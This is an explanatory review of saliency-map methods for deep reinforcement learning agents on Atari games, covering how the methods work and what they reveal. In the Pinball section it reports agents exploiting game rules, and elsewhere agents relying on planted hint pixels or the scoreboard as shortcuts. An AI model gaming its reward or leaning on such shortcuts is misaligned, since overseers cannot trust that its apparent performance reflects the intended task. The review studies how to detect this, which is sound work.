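The $z^+$ rule also computes a pixel's contribution as its weight times its brightness. A black pixel has brightness 0, so it never receives relevance, even when an empty lane is what matters. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still relies on LRP for Atari agents, but uses the $w^2$ rule for the first layer. This rule shares relevance in proportion to the squared weights and ignores brightness, so black pixels can receive relevance, but so can pixels that contributed nothing in that frame.

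### Changing the image

Perturbation methods need no access to the weights. They alter part of the frame, run the network again and measure how much the output changes. The oldest version, occlusion, slides a black or grey patch across the frame and scores each position by the drop in Q-value, $Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s',\hat a)$, where $s$ is the original frame, $s'$ is the frame with the patch and $\hat a$ is the action the agent chose in $s$.

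Covering the image one patch at a time takes one forward pass per patch, so smaller patches take longer. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) reports about 11 seconds per map for single-pixel patches and 2.8 seconds for 2-by-2 patches on one graphics card. A patch also adds new edges and colours to the image. A black patch does little harm in games with a black background, where it erases whatever it covers, but a grey one on the same background might look like an object.

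Greydanus and colleagues replaced the patch with a local blur, which removes detail while adding as little as possible. They mix the frame $I$ with a blurred copy $A(I)$, using a mask $M$ that is strongest at the chosen location $(i,j)$:

$$\Phi(I,i,j) = I \odot (1-M) + A(I) \odot M$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels, so it falls from 1 at the centre to about 0.61 five pixels away and 0.14 ten pixels away. Blurring a ball smears it out and leaves its position uncertain. The score is half the squared change in the logits $\pi_u$, which are the actor's raw scores for the actions:

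$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \| \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(\Phi(I,i,j)) \|^2$$

A separate map for the critic uses half the squared change in its value estimate. Greydanus and colleagues blur an 80-by-80 frame only at every fifth pixel in each direction. This takes 16 × 16 = 256 forward passes, instead of the 6,400 needed to blur at every pixel, and the same passes produce both maps. The maps have lower resolution as a result, since each blur may cover several small objects.

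Blurring a flat area changes nothing, so empty space always scores 0, whether or not the agent relies on it. The blur also affects only the current frame, but these agents had a recurrent memory of earlier frames. The ball could therefore score low even when it mattered, because the agent had already stored its path.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, perturb whole objects. They find the objects by template matching, which slides a stored picture of, say, a ghost across the screen and records where the match is close. They then paint over one object at a time in the background colour and compute

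$$w = Q(s,\hat a) - Q(s_o,\hat a)$$

where $s_o$ is the frame without the object. A positive $w$ marks a "good" object, whose removal lowers the expected reward, and a negative $w$ marks a "bad" one. Unlike a squared score, this one keeps its sign. Iyer and colleagues put the cost at $2k$ forward passes for $k$ objects, although $k+1$ would be enough, since the original frame needs only one. The companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), likewise describes the cost as proportional to the number of objects.

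Object maps are easier to read, but someone has to supply the templates. If the network depends on something that has no template, such as the score display or a stray pixel at the screen's edge, the map cannot show it. Removing an object can also produce a frame that is impossible in the game, such as Pong without a paddle, and the network's response to such a frame may have little to do with how it normally plays.

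There is a further problem with changing one thing at a time. Suppose an output is 1 if the network can see either cue A or cue B, and 0 otherwise. Hiding A alone changes nothing, and neither does hiding B alone, so both score 0. This is a realistic worry in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball. RISE, a method from image classification that Huber, Limmer and André also tested, deals with it by hiding many regions at once. It runs the network on $N$ randomly masked frames and gives each pixel $\lambda$ the average output over the masks that left it visible:

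$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{pN}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Q(I \odot M_i, \hat a)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that a mask leaves a given region visible. With $p = 0.5$, cues A and B each score 1, because the output is always 1 when either is visible. An irrelevant pixel scores 0.75, the share of masks that leave at least one cue visible. So RISE separates the cues from the background by only 0.25, and random sampling adds noise. Computing a map with 3,000 masks took about 5 seconds.

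LIME, another method from image classification, divides the frame into patches of similar pixels, hides random combinations of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the agent's output based on which patches are visible. The model's weights form the saliency map. The map's quality depends on how well the patches match the objects in the frame, and the slowest settings took 34 seconds per map.

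### Does the change affect this action in particular?

An agent's choice depends on how its actions compare, which neither the blur score nor the object score measures. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's queen makes all of White's moves much worse, so the older scores mark that queen as important, although it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move more attractive. This changes the policy and so produces a high blur score, but the pawn doesn't explain the move Stockfish played.

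Their method, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), first turns the Q-values into proportions with the softmax function:

$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

If the change shifts all Q-values equally, $\Delta p$ is 0. SARFA then checks whether the change reshuffled the other actions. It applies softmax to those actions alone, which gives a distribution $P_{\text{rem}}$, and measures how far this moved using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows without limit as they separate:

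$$D_{KL} = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \log \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}$$

The final score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose a network outputs (2, 1, 1) for three actions, so the agent prefers the first action, with a softmax probability of about 0.58. The table compares three changes to the image.

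| Outputs after the change | Blur score | Object score | Probability of first action | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 2) | 1.5 | −1 | 0.58 | 0 |
| (1.5, 1, 1) | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.19 |

Adding 1 to every output doesn't change the policy, yet it gives the highest blur score in the table. Lowering only the first output by 0.5 gives one-twelfth of that score, but it cuts the action's probability from 0.58 to 0.45. SARFA correctly ranks the second change higher. In the second row, the other two actions keep equal shares, so $K = 1$ and $S = 2 \times 0.124 / 1.124 \approx 0.22$.

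The last row is less favourable to SARFA. The first action's output is unchanged and only the other two move, which is the kind of change that $K$ should penalize. $K$ does fall to 0.75, but the score drops only from 0.195 to 0.189, because when $\Delta p$ is small, the harmonic mean is close to $2\Delta p$ for almost any $K$. With $\Delta p = 0.1$, the divergence would have to reach 9 to bring the score down from 0.18 to 0.1. The penalty can still matter, since Puri and colleagues found in tests on 100 chess puzzles that the harmonic mean matched experts' choice of important pieces better than $\Delta p$ alone. This may be because Stockfish's evaluations differ by more than the numbers in this example.

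The SARFA formula is best taken from the original paper, because the appendix of Huber, Limmer and André's benchmark gives $K$ as the divergence itself, without the $1/(1 + D_{KL})$ step. In the second row of the table, this would make both $K$ and the score 0, although the perturbation affects only the chosen action.

SARFA needs as many forward passes as the perturbation method it is paired with. For Atari that method is the local blur, so SARFA shares the blur's weaknesses. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that SARFA can't show when the absence of something matters, that some perturbations produce impossible states, and that it scores each feature separately.

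### Learned masks

Instead of testing regions one by one, a second network can learn to predict which pixels the agent needs. Shi, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, do this with a network called SSINet. For each frame $s$ it outputs a mask $g(s)$ with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and multiplies the frame by it. Training pursues two goals:

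$$f(g(s) \odot s) \approx f(s), \qquad \text{with } \|g(s)\|_1 \text{ as small as possible}$$

The agent $f$ should act on the masked frame as it did on the full frame, and the sum of the mask's values, $\|g(s)\|_1$, should be small. Without the second requirement, a mask of all ones would be a perfect solution.

Training has two stages. The agent first learns the game in the usual way, then plays it to generate pairs of frames and actions. The agent's weights are then frozen, and only the part of SSINet that produces the mask learns from these pairs, using the agent's own convolutional layers to process the frame. This requires no pixel labels, and after training, computing a map takes a single forward pass. However, every agent requires a new training run.

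Zuo, Khan and colleagues, in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, a paper from the 2025 IJCAI conference, extend the idea with VisionMask, which draws a separate mask $m_i$ for every action $i$. Each mask gives two test images:

$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i), \qquad \tilde{s}_i = s \odot (1 - m_i) + r \odot m_i$$

The first keeps the pixels the mask selects and fills the rest with a reference value $r$, and the second fills the selected pixels with $r$ and keeps the rest. Zuo and colleagues got the best results by setting $r$ to the game's background. SSINet instead multiplies the hidden pixels by 0, which always turns them black.

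VisionMask's training loss has three parts:

- The action loss rewards the chosen action's mask for making the agent choose that action. It also requires the action's score to be higher under its own mask than under the masks of other actions.
- The entropy loss pushes the agent towards equal probabilities for all actions when it sees only the unselected pixels.
- The area loss penalizes the gap between the average mask value and a preset target, which stops the mask from covering the whole frame.

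The first two parts test whether the selected pixels are enough to produce the action and whether the remaining pixels still favour any action. SSINet makes only the first test. Zuo and colleagues criticize perturbation maps because a frame filtered through one often fails to reproduce the agent's action. They train VisionMask for almost exactly this test, so its high scores are not surprising.

A learned mask can still be misleading. If either of two cues is enough to produce the action, the smallest mask keeps one and drops the other, even though the agent may use both. In VisionMask, the size of the highlighted region also depends partly on an area target chosen by the researcher. More seriously, the mask network can use any mask that makes the frozen agent produce the right action. It might cut the frame into a shape that triggers the action, even if the agent doesn't rely on those pixels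 in a normal frame. Supporting Shi and colleagues' description of the features they find as "causal" would require changing those features in the game itself.

### Policy, value or one Q-value?

Which output one chooses to explain can matter as much as which method one uses. In Wang and colleagues' maps of the driving game Enduro, the value stream was sensitive to the score display and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage stream was sensitive to cars directly ahead. When no car was close, its map was almost empty because steering left or right made little difference.

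A Q-value combines the value of the state with the advantage of the action. In a dueling network, its derivative is the derivative of the state value $V$ plus that of the advantage term, and $V$ is usually far larger than the advantage. Wang and colleagues report that in Seaquest, for a network without separate streams, the average state value was about 15, while the best action's Q-value exceeded the next best by only about 0.04. If a pixel shifts the state value by 1 and one action's advantage by 0.05, a map of that action's Q-value will show 1.05, though only the 0.05 can affect which action the agent chooses.

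The same imbalance affects relevance propagation. With a state value of 15 and an advantage of 0.04, Huber, Schiller and André's rule would send about 99.7% of the relevance to the value stream. They avoid the problem by colouring the relevance from the two streams differently. The imbalance affects SARFA in another way. For two actions with Q-values of 15.04 and 15.00, softmax gives probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. A change that swapped the two values would switch the agent's choice of action but get a SARFA score of only about 0.04.

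Even so, SARFA is much less sensitive to the state value than the other perturbation methods. Huber, Limmer and André found that occlusion, blur, RISE and LIME regularly highlighted the score display, which indicates how well the game is going, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. A researcher who wants to know why the agent moved left rather than right should therefore explain a difference between action values, such as $Q(s,\text{left}) - Q(s,\text{right})$, in which the state value cancels out. The value map is more useful for finding out what the agent expects to happen.

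Looking at the outputs separately can also expose faults that are not visible in the score. During development, one version of Rosynski and colleagues' dueling agent scored over 3,000 points, about as well as a comparable network. Guided backpropagation showed that only the advantage stream had learned anything, while the gradients of the value stream were strong but chaotic. They traced this to two programming errors: a wrongly connected layer and a mistake in merging the two streams.

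## What did saliency maps suggest about how Atari agents play?

Greydanus and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to read an agent's strategy from saliency maps. They trained actor-critic agents on six games. After 40 million frames, the agents for Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout scored well above human baselines, but those for Ms. Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro never reached them. Each agent saw one grey frame at a time, so it could tell which way a ball was moving only by using its recurrent memory of earlier frames. The researchers made 2,000-frame videos of the three strong agents playing, with the actor's blur map in blue and the critic's in red, then watched them and noted whatever stood out.

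### The kill shot in Pong

The Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent couldn't return. As the ball approached, the saliency maps highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, and not even the ball. After the agent hit the shot, the highlights centred entirely on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had exploited the game's determinism by learning a precise series of actions that reliably won the point, and had overfitted to this one opponent. Before seeing the maps, they had thought from ordinary video that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top.

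Low saliency on the ball doesn't necessarily mean that the agent memorized a series of actions, though. The blur left the agent's memory of earlier frames intact, so an agent that had already predicted where the ball would arrive could make the same move. Blurring the ball in every frame after the opponent hits it, or starting it on a path that never occurs in normal play, could separate the two explanations. Blüml and colleagues' finding that changing the opponent's movement lowers the score fits the claim about the opponent, but it also fits an agent that uses the opponent's paddle as a guide to the ball.

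The saliency map after the shot is also weak evidence. By then no move can affect the point, so changes in the actor's logits have no consequence. The critic is predicting whether the agent will score, and that prediction would obviously depend on the ball.

### How much does memory matter?

Greydanus and colleagues also tried to measure the role of memory. They shrank the agent's memory vector by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. Space Invaders showed no clear pattern, but in Pong and Breakout the change was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. This would fit an agent that uses remembered ball positions to time its return. They called the result preliminary because the policy might be most sensitive at that moment to any disturbance, not only to changes in memory.

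This caution seems right. If the logits were simply proportional to the memory vector, a 1% cut would lower each of them by 1%. A logit of 10 would then change by 0.1 and a logit of 1 by 0.01, so the test would pick out the moments when the outputs are large, whatever the memory contained. There is also evidence that a Breakout agent's outputs differ most at just this point. For a DQN, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* tracked the relative gap between the best and worst actions:

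$$\Delta q = \frac{q_{\max} - q_{\min}}{q_{\max}}$$

In the fully trained network, the gap stayed near 0 except when a falling ball had reached the height at which the agent had to act. A useful control would be to also shrink the image features by 1% and check whether the policy reacts at the same moments.

In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) used a different method to study memory in similar agents. They compressed a trained network's memory and image features into short codes and rounded every number in those codes to −1, 0 or +1. The agent then had a finite number of memory states and observations, so they could write its policy as a table showing which state follows each combination of state and observation. They then merged entries to get the smallest equivalent table.

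Koul and colleagues reduced a Pong agent with a perfect score of 21 to 3 states, one per action, and 10 observations. Each observation led to the same action regardless of the previous state, so they concluded that the agent needed no memory. The Breakout and Space Invaders agents used both memory and the screen. The Bowling agent ignored the screen and repeated a fixed loop of moves.

If the Pong result also applied to the earlier agent, neither a remembered ball path nor a memorized sequence would explain the kill shot. But the result is weaker than it looks, because the table had 373 states and 372 observations before merging and came from games in a deterministic emulator, so nearly every observation may have occurred with only one memory state. If so, the data can't show whether the state or the observation determined the move, and minimizing the number of states will produce a table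 in which the observation determines it. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, that merging can combine states that differ in meaning, which obscures how the policy works.

### Targets and tunnels

On plain video, the Space Invaders agent seemed to aim, but Greydanus and colleagues couldn't tell whether it was picking out individual aliens or firing into dense groups. In the saliency maps, they saw the actor's highlight settle on one alien before the agent fired at it. The critic's highlight then appeared on the same alien, which they interpreted as anticipation of the reward. They called this a sophisticated aiming strategy.

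The critic's highlight makes sense because the expected reward depends on an alien that a shot is about to hit. The actor's highlight doesn't establish that the agent chooses a target in advance. If the agent simply fired whenever an alien was in line with its cannon, its actions would also depend on that alien, probably for several frames. One could remove the highlighted alien and see whether the agent still fires.

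In Breakout, Greydanus and colleagues expected possible tunnel sites to be salient from early in the game, but the critic's map was fairly inactive before tunnelling began. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it did so for the next 70 frames. They described this as a "tunneling mode" that the agent enters and leaves within a single frame.

This highlight comes from the critic, so it shows that the value estimate depended on that part of the wall, not that the agent was steering the ball there. A good critic should respond to a half-finished tunnel even if the ball got there by luck, because the tunnel makes a run of points more likely. The blur may also contribute, since it changes little within an unbroken row of bricks but more at the edge of a gap. Saliency could therefore jump when a brick disappears.

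Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, shifted the bricks sideways while another agent played Breakout and found that the saliency highlight did not reliably follow the tunnel. They also quote a more modest interpretation by Nikulin and colleagues, who speculated that their own Breakout agent had no concept of digging a tunnel and just kept hitting the places it had already hit.

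### What changes during training

Greydanus and colleagues compared copies of each agent saved ten million frames apart, using frames from the finished agents' games. The early Breakout maps were unfocused. Later, the actor's map focused on the ball and paddle, while the critic's highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the bricks. The actor and critic generally depended on very different regions in the other games too.

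In Space Invaders, the half-trained agents' maps centred on the shield in front of the ship, and the researchers thought these agents were firing upwards without aiming. The fully trained agent's map highlighted targets, including the valuable ship at the top of the screen. In Pong, saliency shifted slightly towards the ball, which fits poorly with the idea that a kill shot needs little attention to the ball.

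A half-trained agent rarely reaches the positions that a fully trained agent does, so its unfocused maps may partly reflect unfamiliar frames. The raw blur scores are also hard to compare between copies of the agent because they grow with the size of the network's outputs.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* dealt with the second problem by measuring relative relevance. The researchers trained six DQNs on Breakout and saved each one 200 times, once per epoch of 100,000 updates. They gave every saved network the same frames from a fully trained agent's game, computed maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, and divided each object's share of the relevance by its share of the screen:

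$$r = \frac{R_o / R}{A_o / A}$$

Here $R_o$ and $A_o$ are the object's relevance and area, and $R$ and $A$ are the totals for the frame. An object that covers 1% of the frame and receives 8% of the relevance has a score of 8. The ball's score rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well, and the paddle's followed a few epochs later. After about 40 to 50 epochs, relevance began to rise on the tunnel, which the researchers defined as the cleared part of the leftmost and rightmost brick columns. The tunnel's relevance levelled off around epoch 80. They took this as the point where the networks moved to a tunnel-building strategy.

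Because the frames never changed, the shift must have come from the networks. A version of the network with no hidden layer between its convolutions and its Q-values never developed the tunnel response. It learned to follow the ball but missed it about one time in four.

However, gradient maps of the same six DQNs showed no weight on the tunnel at any stage. The researchers prefer the relevance maps, but some of the tunnel's relevance may be an artefact. A cleared column is black, and the $w^2$ rule in the first layer spreads each unit's relevance over a whole 8-by-8 patch, so bricks next to a gap can pass relevance into it. Even if the response to the tunnel is real, the map explains a Q-value, which consists mostly of the value of the state. It would show that the network has learned that tunnels are valuable, but not that it plans to dig them.

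The trained agent also failed in a way that makes strategic understanding less plausible. Late in a game, it sometimes lost the ball with its paddle half hidden at the right edge, and then kept choosing "right". Nothing on the screen changed, so the network kept giving the same output until a random action launched a new ball. Relevance on the paddle peaked as the agent tried to intercept the ball and almost vanished after the miss. The researchers attributed the failure to a lack of training on nearly cleared walls.

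*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms the early part of this sequence and corrects the later part. It tracked A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN (a DQN that predicts the distribution of future reward) through training on four games, measuring the share of relevance on each object over a fixed set of 50 frames. In Breakout, relevance shifted from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle under all four algorithms before the agents' scores improved noticeably. It then returned to the bricks under DQN and QR-DQN, where they ended up with about 60% of the relevance, compared with about 20% under A2C and PPO. The late shift towards the bricks therefore seems to be partly a trait of DQN-type training, not a stage every good Breakout agent goes through.

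The 2025 study also tested what the maps implied by recolouring parts of the screen. When the bricks changed colour, the scores of DQN and QR-DQN fell almost to zero at points during training, while A2C and PPO played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above the bricks made no measurable difference to any of the four agents. This is good evidence that the DQN-type agents depended on how the bricks looked, but it doesn't show what they used the bricks for.

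### What the weak agents seemed to miss

Greydanus and colleagues used saliency maps to debug their weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating dots changes how a corridor looks, and several partially trained agents seemed to track these changes as a proxy for Ms. Pac-Man's position. The agents' maps highlighted neither her nor the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost scores zero. They suggested that the agents had too little signal to learn to avoid ghosts.

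That is a reasonable hypothesis, but an agent that is caught still loses future reward, so it gets some training signal to avoid being caught. The agents also saw greyscale frames, in which a red ghost may stand out less than in the colour pictures. Adding a penalty for being caught and retraining the agent would have tested the hypothesis.

In Frostbite, where the player leaps between floating platforms, the agent's map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen instead of the platform the agent was about to jump to. In Enduro, the map highlighted the distant mountains, "presumably as a navigation anchor", but not a car ahead. Greydanus and colleagues regarded both as distractions that kept the agents from playing well. But the maps can't show whether these objects distracted the agents or the agents had not yet learned to use anything better.

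Other researchers interpreted the same part of the Enduro screen differently. The dueling network of Wang and colleagues averaged about 2,258 points, compared with 861 for a human. Its value stream was also sensitive to the horizon, which they saw as useful foresight because new cars appear there. Yang and colleagues (2018), quoted by Atrey and colleagues, suggested that their agent recognized dawn from the colours of the sky and mountains, and so prepared early for the next race. These accounts could all be correct, since the agents and the saliency methods differed. Repainting the mountains or removing distant cars would help distinguish between them.

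Wang and colleagues also concluded that the advantage stream responds only when a car is immediately in front. They illustrate this with two frames, one with a car close ahead and one without, which are too few to show that the stream doesn't respond in other situations.

Zahavy and colleagues offer the boldest interpretation. They print three gradient maps of Seaquest frames containing a diver. In the first, the network responds to the diver while the agent shoots at it, and they write in the caption that the diver was "misunderstood as an enemy". In the second, the network responds to both a diver and an enemy, and in the third it doesn't respond to the diver.

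A gradient map shows that the diver's pixels affect the prediction, but not how the network represents the diver. The agent may have been shooting because it shoots most of the time. It also had little incentive to collect divers, since the game awards points for them only once the submarine surfaces with six, and reward clipping shrinks the bonus. Atrey and colleagues call the claim unfalsifiable, because it is unclear what would count against "misunderstanding". A narrower claim, that the network treats divers as enemies, would be testable, because replacing a diver with an enemy in the same place should then hardly change the network's Q-values.

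### Frames without experiments

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents based on saliency maps, spread across 11 of the papers. Forty of the claims were explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The 46 claims include eight from Greydanus and colleagues, two from Zahavy and colleagues and one from Wang and colleagues, all without an experiment. Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on agents that could cheat using "hint pixels" and with a survey of 31 students, but neither check tested the strategies they attributed to their ordinary agents.

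Most of these interpretations began with someone watching a trained agent and choosing frames that seemed meaningful. With thousands of frames, it is easy to find a few that fit a story, and the ones that don't fit are rarely published. Two of the three claims with further evidence came from Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who tested them by modifying the game. Their maps suggested that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet right next to the agent, which went past without eating it.

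## Can a saliency map expose an agent that scores well for the wrong reason?

Nobody knew independently what the agents discussed so far had learned, so there was no correct answer to check an interpretation against. Greydanus and colleagues provided one for some of their agents. They added a cue to the screen, trained agents that could use it to cheat, and tested whether blur maps would reveal the cheating.

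### A planted cue

Greydanus and colleagues used a strong agent as the expert and encoded its preferred action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, with a bright pixel marking the action. They then trained new agents to imitate the expert, which an agent could do by learning the game or by reading the hint. Control agents had the same training but with random values in the hint pixels, so they had to rely on the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. Their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and the maps of the agents given real hints highlighted the hint pixels.

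This result shows that a blur map can find a strong cue when the researcher knows where to look. The planted cue was very easy to find because it always gave the right answer, nothing else shared its part of the screen, and blurring it removed everything the agent needed. An accidental shortcut could be harder to find because it might matter in only a few frames or overlap with an object the agent should use anyway.

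The experiment also doesn't show how often maps raise false alarms. The control agents provide one check, since random pixels in the same place did not produce the same highlight. But a researcher who doesn't know the cue in advance has to judge every highlight, and many of them will be harmless. Suppose that 5 agents in 100 use a shortcut, and that maps reveal all of them but also show something suspicious in a tenth of the others. The maps would flag about 15 agents, and about two-thirds of those warnings would be false. Estimating the real rate would require many agents whose cues are known, examined by people who don't know which agents use a shortcut.

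A saliency map is mainly useful for suggesting which pixels to scramble. Once someone suspects that an agent relies on the hint pixels, scrambling them during play is a more direct test than the map. A cheating agent should then play badly, and a control agent should play as before.

### Do the maps help people?

Greydanus and colleagues also showed 31 students videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked each time which agent had the more robust strategy. The number who chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%) with the maps, and the number who chose the cheating agent fell from 15 to 8. Five couldn't tell either time.

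The maps probably helped, but the survey had no comparison group that watched the plain videos twice. A second viewing, or the hint that the new videos contained something important, might have changed some answers. The totals also don't show how many students changed their minds. A shift this lopsided would occur by chance about 1.6% of the time if seven students switched to the control agent and nobody switched away, but about 6.5% of the time if nine switched to it and two switched away.

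The students' answers about what each agent was looking at are more convincing. Without maps, 21 of the 31 thought the cheating agent mainly used the ball, while with maps, 21 named the hint pixels. A third of the students still missed the hint pixels that the maps highlighted, in some cases because the maps also highlighted the ball.

A larger study had less encouraging results. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed 133 people recruited online short clips of three Pac-Man agents. One agent was trained on the normal score, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Some participants saw randomly chosen clips, and others saw moments when the agent's best action had a much higher Q-value than the next best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps, made with the argmax version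 of relevance propagation. Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent, describe its strategy, and choose which of two agents they would want to play for them.

Choosing better clips helped significantly, but adding saliency maps did not. With well-chosen clips, the average score for picking important objects was 2.50 without maps and 2.55 with them. With random clips, adding maps lowered the score from 1.50 to 0.73. This may have been real harm despite the p-value of 0.965, because Huber and colleagues tested only for improvement.

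Saliency maps raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54% to 65% when the clips were random (p = 0.062), and improved written descriptions of strategy when the clips were well chosen (p = 0.088). Both benefits were marginal, and chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.1 in the nine comparisons made.

Participants may have ignored the maps, since fewer than a third of their explanations mentioned the highlighting. In pilot studies, some people misread widely spread highlights as a sign that an agent was good because it considered more information, but the agent had not yet learned what mattered. The maps also did little to reveal the agents' different goals. They mostly highlighted the area around Pac-Man, and Huber and colleagues suspect that the agents did not respond directly to the objects they had been trained to pursue.

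Other user studies fit this pattern. Iyer and colleagues found that people predicted Pac-Man's moves equally well from object saliency maps and from plain screenshots. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues found that maps for image classifiers helped people notice some of the features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) tries a different kind of explanation. It combines clips of the agent with a breakdown of its expected reward by source, and tests whether people can then rank the agent's priorities.

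The students in the hint-pixel survey had an easier task than Huber and colleagues' participants because they only had to notice that an odd part of the screen was highlighted. Working out a strategy from highlights on ordinary game objects requires knowing what the agent does with those objects.

### The Pinball agent

The best-known case of saliency maps exposing an Atari agent that scored well for the wrong reason comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, whose title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers trained a DQN on Video Pinball, where it scored far above human level. Late in training, its relevance maps highlighted a few high-scoring targets and showed almost nothing on the flippers, the paddles meant to keep the ball in play, so the researchers looked more closely at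 the games.

They found that the agent didn't use the flippers. It controlled the ball by "nudging" the table, which the game allows as long as the table doesn't tilt. The agent first steered the ball through a pipe at the top right exactly four times, which earned an extra ball. During this phase the maps highlighted icons at the bottom of the screen that change with every pass. After the fourth pass, the maps highlighted a pipe at the top left instead, and the agent bounced the ball through that one indefinitely.

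The maps were useful in Pinball because they prompted someone to look, but the trick could have been found without them. It is visible in the agent's behaviour, and a log of its joystick moves would have shown that it never used the flippers. In the hint-pixel experiment, by contrast, cheating and honest agents looked the same in play.

It is also debatable whether the agent scored for a wrong reason. It exploited a weakness in the game's rules, which the researchers call a clever way to maximize reward. A real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves, so the skill would not transfer, but the agent may have learned the Atari version very well. By contrast, an agent that relies on hint pixels fails as soon as the hints disappear, even if the rules stay the same.

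The same work contains a better-tested example from image classification. Relevance maps showed that a classifier recognized horses partly by a photographer's source tag, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures sharply reduced the classifier's confidence, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". The equivalent test in Pinball would be to erase the flippers from the screen and see whether the agent plays differently.

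People can also look at maps and miss a shortcut. A second classifier in this study, a deep network, had learned to recognize aeroplanes partly from the padding that preprocessing added at the edges of pictures. The researchers had inspected its maps for all 20 types of object without noticing this. They found it only with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which shrinks the maps to a common size and automatically groups similar ones for a person to examine. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output. SpRAy makes people less likely to miss a rare pattern among thousands of maps, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is a problem.

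### Cues that nobody planted

Many Atari games display the score, and an agent might come to depend on it. Zahavy and colleagues suspected this in Breakout, where a player who clears the first wall of bricks gets a second that looks the same except for the displayed score. Each wall is worth 448 points, and the best agents of the time scored about 450, so they seemed to do badly on the second wall. Gradient maps showed that the score pixels affected the DQN's predictions, and the researchers proposed that the network had overfitted to them.

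The maps support only part of this explanation. The score indicates how many bricks are left, so a good value estimate could depend on it without affecting the agent's moves. The low scores could also have other causes. Zahavy and colleagues' own agent tended to get stuck when few bricks remained, with the ball bouncing in a fixed pattern that missed them. They suggested training an agent without the score pixels, which would be a good test. Atrey and colleagues later altered the displayed score in another game, Amidar. The agents in the 2025 recolouring tests coped with a changed score display in Breakout, but a recoloured number may still be readable.

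Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) took a similar suspicion further with Sonic the Hedgehog in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on 47 levels, rewarding them for moving right, and then tested them on 11 new levels. Blur maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. All of these change as Sonic advances, so an agent can use them to track its progress and choose its next action. These cues can mislead the agent on a new level, where the same timer reading coincides with a different obstacle.

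Song and colleagues then trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. They also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out, and the average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40, so the gains are probably real.

The scoreboard-only agent shows that the scoreboard is enough to memorize the training levels, and the blackout shows that seeing it hurts performance on new levels. But both experiments used newly trained agents, so neither directly shows how much the agent in the maps relied on the scoreboard. Freezing the timer while that agent played would have shown this. The scoreboard also can't be the whole problem, since rewards on new levels stayed low without it.

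Song and colleagues call this failure observational overfitting, and describe it by splitting the observation into two parts:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game and $\theta$ identifies the level. The function $f$ produces the features that mean the same thing on every level, such as enemies. The function $g_\theta$ produces features whose meaning changes between levels, such as the timer or the background. The function $h$ combines them into the picture the agent sees.

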